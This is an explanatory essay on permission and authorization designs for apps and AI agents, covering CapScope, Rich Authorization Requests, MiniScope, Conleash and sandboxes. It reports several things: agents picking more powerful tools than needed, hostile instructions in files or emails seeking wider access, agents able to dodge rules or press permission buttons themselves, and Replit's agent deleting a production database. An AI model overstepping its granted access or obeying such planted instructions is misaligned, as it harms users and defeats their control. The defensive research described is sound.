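Buttons would have been enough for 91 of the apps, or 95 with a special button for scheduled tasks and some redesign. These figures count kinds of use, so an app that checks the phone's location all day counts once. Most of the individual requests that Wijesekera and colleagues logged came from apps that were not visible to the user.

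Roesner and colleagues also read reports of 70 access-control bugs in Chrome and Firefox and judged that their design would have prevented 61.

They built a working prototype, but their two surveys, of 139 and 186 people, asked about existing systems. In the first, over 40% wrongly believed that apps could read the clipboard only when the user pasted something. The second used screenshots of Android apps. Most people thought an app couldn't use the camera before they pressed the relevant button, and even more thought it shouldn't be able to. Respondents were less strict about location. In Yee's terms, the new buttons would reduce what an app can do (R) to what people already believe it can do (P), which may be easier than correcting the belief. But nobody in the surveys used them, so the answers don't show whether people would understand them.

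Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012) sorted 83 phone permissions in *How to Ask For Permission* and reached a lower figure. They asked whether the user could easily undo the action, whether abuse would merely be annoying, whether the user had started the action or could alter it, and whether it had to work when the user wasn't there to approve it. On their analysis, choosers and buttons could handle 23% of the permissions, the phone could grant 55% automatically, 16% would still need a prompt, and 6% would need a warning at installation. The 23% isn't directly comparable with the 62% above because it counts permissions rather than uses, and because they first set aside everything harmless or easy to undo.

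They then analysed the behaviour of 20 popular iPhone apps and found that their scheme would produce an average of 0.25 prompts per app. They did not test the scheme on users.

A user can also click a permission button without meaning to grant access. Roesner and colleagues imagine a game of noughts and crosses in which the squares are location buttons, so a player who presses one to make a move also shares her location.

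### When the agent does the choosing

When Ruth tells her assistant to "sort out my trip", she doesn't name any specific objects. The assistant has to find the booking among thousands of letters, decide which calendar matters and choose a hotel. Ruth would be doing much of the assistant's work if she had to pick every letter herself. But if her request counted as picking everything relevant, the assistant would decide what was relevant and so set the limits of its own access.

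Felt and colleagues had already noted that buttons can't represent actions the user didn't start, which include most of an agent's actions. An agent that operates the screen might also press the buttons itself. Roesner's design would prevent this because it accepts input only from physical devices such as a mouse or touchscreen. Ruth would be safer, but the agent would have to stop and wait for her.

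Agents don't reliably limit themselves. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool over 30% of the time, although a weaker one would have been enough.

One response is to limit an agent's authority before it reads anything that might mislead it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, which does this for coding agents. Before the agent sees any project files or tool output, CapScope uses a prediction of what the task will require to set a ceiling on the agent's authority. When the agent later delegates a subtask, a single request describes the subtask and proposes the access for it, which must fit under the ceiling. As with the file chooser, whoever assigns the work also grants the access, but here a model assigns the work. A hostile instruction in a file can't raise the ceiling,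 though a poor prediction can set it too high.

Ruth could still pick the folder of tour documents and the choir's calendar herself before the assistant begins, then leave it to work within them.

### Requests that name the amount and the payee

A program can also make its request as specific as a choice. Rich Authorization Requests, a 2023 extension to OAuth, let a program send a structured description of what it wants in addition to scopes or in place of them. Suppose the assistant needs to pay a €240 deposit for the choir's coach:

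| | Bare scope | Rich Authorization Request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the assistant sends | `payments` | Type: payment; amount: €240.00; payee: Hill Coaches; the payee's account number |
| What the consent screen can say | "Make payments from your account" | "Pay €240.00 to Hill Coaches" |
| What the bank can enforce | The assistant may make payments | The assistant may make this payment |

The structured request gives Ruth a true and tight bound that she can check against the coach company's invoice. But she has to approve each new payment, and can do so only after the assistant has chosen a payee. "Hill Coaches" is also just a name that somebody supplied, so if the account number came from a fraudulent email, the screen could show the right name above the wrong account. The bank would need to check that the name matches the account, or show Ruth that she had never paid this account before.

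The extension is a data format, and each service defines its own types of request. It therefore doesn't specify how a screen should present the details, and its publication as a standard is not evidence that people understand those details.

Somebody also has to turn Ruth's sentence into a structured request. Surapani and colleagues describe PAuth, which turns plain language into narrow permissions for each task. They warn that the division into tasks can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may produce a request for more than the user intended. They think researchers should measure false refusals and the burden on users, as well as the attacks such a system blocks.

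### The smallest set of scopes for a task

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, keep the ordinary scopes but have a program calculate which ones a task needs. The agent first submits its plan as a list of calls to services. MiniScope looks up which scopes allow each call and finds the cheapest set that covers the plan. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the set includes scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, the program minimizes

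Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

on the condition that at least one chosen scope allows each planned call. A scope's cost is the number of different calls it permits. MiniScope then asks the user for any scopes she hasn't already granted, and blocks calls outside them.

The calculation is useful because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 possible calls work with more than one scope, and the names are a poor guide to which scope is broader. In Outlook, `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't include everything in `Mail.Read`, despite its name. When language models tried to choose the smallest set of scopes, the leading commercial models were right 70–83% of the time and the open ones 20–34%.

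Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on requests that a language model had written for ten real services, including Gmail and Slack. MiniScope added 1–6% to the time a task took. They also checked the connectors that ChatGPT and Claude used in 2025 and found six that requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading mail, but its scopes also allowed it to change and delete mail.

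MiniScope tested no people, but estimated the burden on users by simulating three months of Gmail requests and several types of user, from one who always chose "Always allow" to one who always chose "Allow once". Depending on the type, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of requests. Someone who gave her assistant ten tasks a day would still see about two to six prompts. MiniScope also assumes that the user's answers are correct. It asks for less access, but it describes scopes in the services' own words, so its requests are no better explained.

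The smallest set of permissions may not be the safest, because counting calls gives permanent deletion the same weight as reading a colour setting. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best set is unique. If one set exposed Ruth's contacts and another of the same size exposed her calendar, MiniScope could choose either, even though Ruth might strongly prefer one.

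MiniScope also can't set limits narrower than the scopes themselves. If a letter tells the assistant to delete it after replying, MiniScope will detect that the new plan needs permission to delete and ask Ruth for it. But if she has allowed the assistant to send mail, MiniScope can't restrict it to sending mail only to her landlord.

### Approvals that stop at a boundary

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they control which tools an agent has but don't, by default, authorize each call. An approval to send one email can therefore cover every later email.

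*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, which reuses an approval only within stated bounds. Conleash describes each call by its data's source, destination and sensitivity, and by what the call does. If the assistant tries to send the coach contract to a booking agent, Ruth might allow it for that file only or for anything in the tour folder. Later calls go through if they are no broader than what she approved in any of the four respects. If the assistant tries to attach a bank statement from another folder, Conleash asks again.

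Users can also write prohibitions in plain English, such as "never send files outside this folder". A language model translates the agent's calls and the prohibitions into a formal description, and ordinary software then applies the rules. The software tracks sensitive data through changes such as compression, so the agent can't evade a rule by putting a forbidden file in an archive.

Conleash made the correct decision on 98.2% of steps in 984 test sequences generated by a language model. However, Li and colleagues derived the correct answers by simulating Conleash's own approval process, so the test shows that the software applies its definition of a boundary consistently, but not that users would draw the boundary in the same place. Conleash had more difficulty with prohibitions. It handled every step correctly in 86.4% of the sequences that broke a prohibition using a single server, and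 in 73.9% of those that used several.

The researchers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers, in which they had identified 291 boundary crossings. Conleash caught 278 and Claude Code's automated review caught 6. The automated review checked for dangerous actions, not for actions beyond an earlier approval, so the gap is mainly evidence that the two tools serve different purposes. The count also leaves out needless prompts, so a program that requested approval for every action would have caught all 291.

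Unlike Zhu, Li and colleagues tested people. Sixteen participants tried both Conleash and ordinary prompts with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow":

- They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash, where it had a boundary, and in 13.3% with the ordinary prompts, where it covered the whole tool.
- Conleash let 41.9% of the agent's calls through under earlier approvals.
- It correctly enforced 45 of the 48 prohibitions that participants wrote. The failures were too vague for it, such as "don't touch my photos".
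- Fifteen participants preferred Conleash, and one had no preference.

Participants also felt better informed and more confident about what they had allowed, but nobody tested this by asking them what the agent could now do. Before the test, 13 of the 16 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts. If they chose a bounded permission for the same reason, it would still limit the damage, but they might not know what it allowed.

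Conleash can't yet express time limits such as "allow for today", so its grants specify the extent of a permission much better than its duration. It is also slow, because the language model takes 4.69 seconds to describe each call unless the software can reuse an earlier description. Checking the rules takes only 8.2 milliseconds.

### Sandboxes as a single limit

A sandbox restricts a program to certain files or services. The coding agent Codex, for example, can run in a container with no network access. People can set up a sandbox without knowing the agent's purpose, and they can state its limits in one sentence, such as "It can change files in this folder and can't send anything out." If the software enforces both parts, the sentence describes the limits of the agent's authority as well as its permissions, because the agent can't act through any other program.

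Limits on files and on network access both matter. Polaris limited only files, so its users could not rely on it to control what a program sent over the network. Ruth could put copies of her tour letters in a sealed folder and have an agent draft an itinerary there. But an assistant that answers her mail must be able to send things out, and any exception that allows this needs its own description.

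According to Wang and colleagues, an agent's sandbox loosens over time as users click "always allow" or grant permissions for a whole session, and no product has a principled way to tighten it again. In July 2025, the coding agent Replit deleted a production database, which they trace to a sandbox that let it write to live systems during development work. The coding tool Aider has no sandbox, so users don't have to configure one.

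Wang and colleagues rate such limits as moderate in the effort they demand and the protection they give, but these ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Researchers could test readability by showing people a sandbox's settings and asking what the agent inside could access.

### From prototype to everyday use

A working prototype proves that software can enforce a limit while some useful programs keep running, but companies may still not adopt the design. Hewlett-Packard had no plans to sell Polaris when its developers described it in 2006. By 2012, browsers and Windows 8 used choosers to grant access to files, but Felt and colleagues found that broader proposals for permission-granting buttons had hardly spread. Their explanation was that no such design could cover a whole permission system.

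App makers have their own reasons to avoid these designs. Android let them send a text message through the phone's own screen, which needed no permission, but they often chose to request a permission and design the screen themselves. Felt and colleagues therefore advise platforms not to offer both routes unless they make the permission route less attractive. An agent's maker faces a similar choice between asking for one folder and asking for the whole drive, and the broader request leaves room for features the maker hasn't built yet.

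Adoption wouldn't show what users understand. When Ruth picks the coach contract, she knows which file she has handed over, but she may not know whether the program can open it again next week or has kept a copy. Roesner and colleagues say explicitly that their design does not cover what an app does with data after receiving it. That omission may matter little for a photo editor, but an agent might quote the contract to a booking company an hour later.
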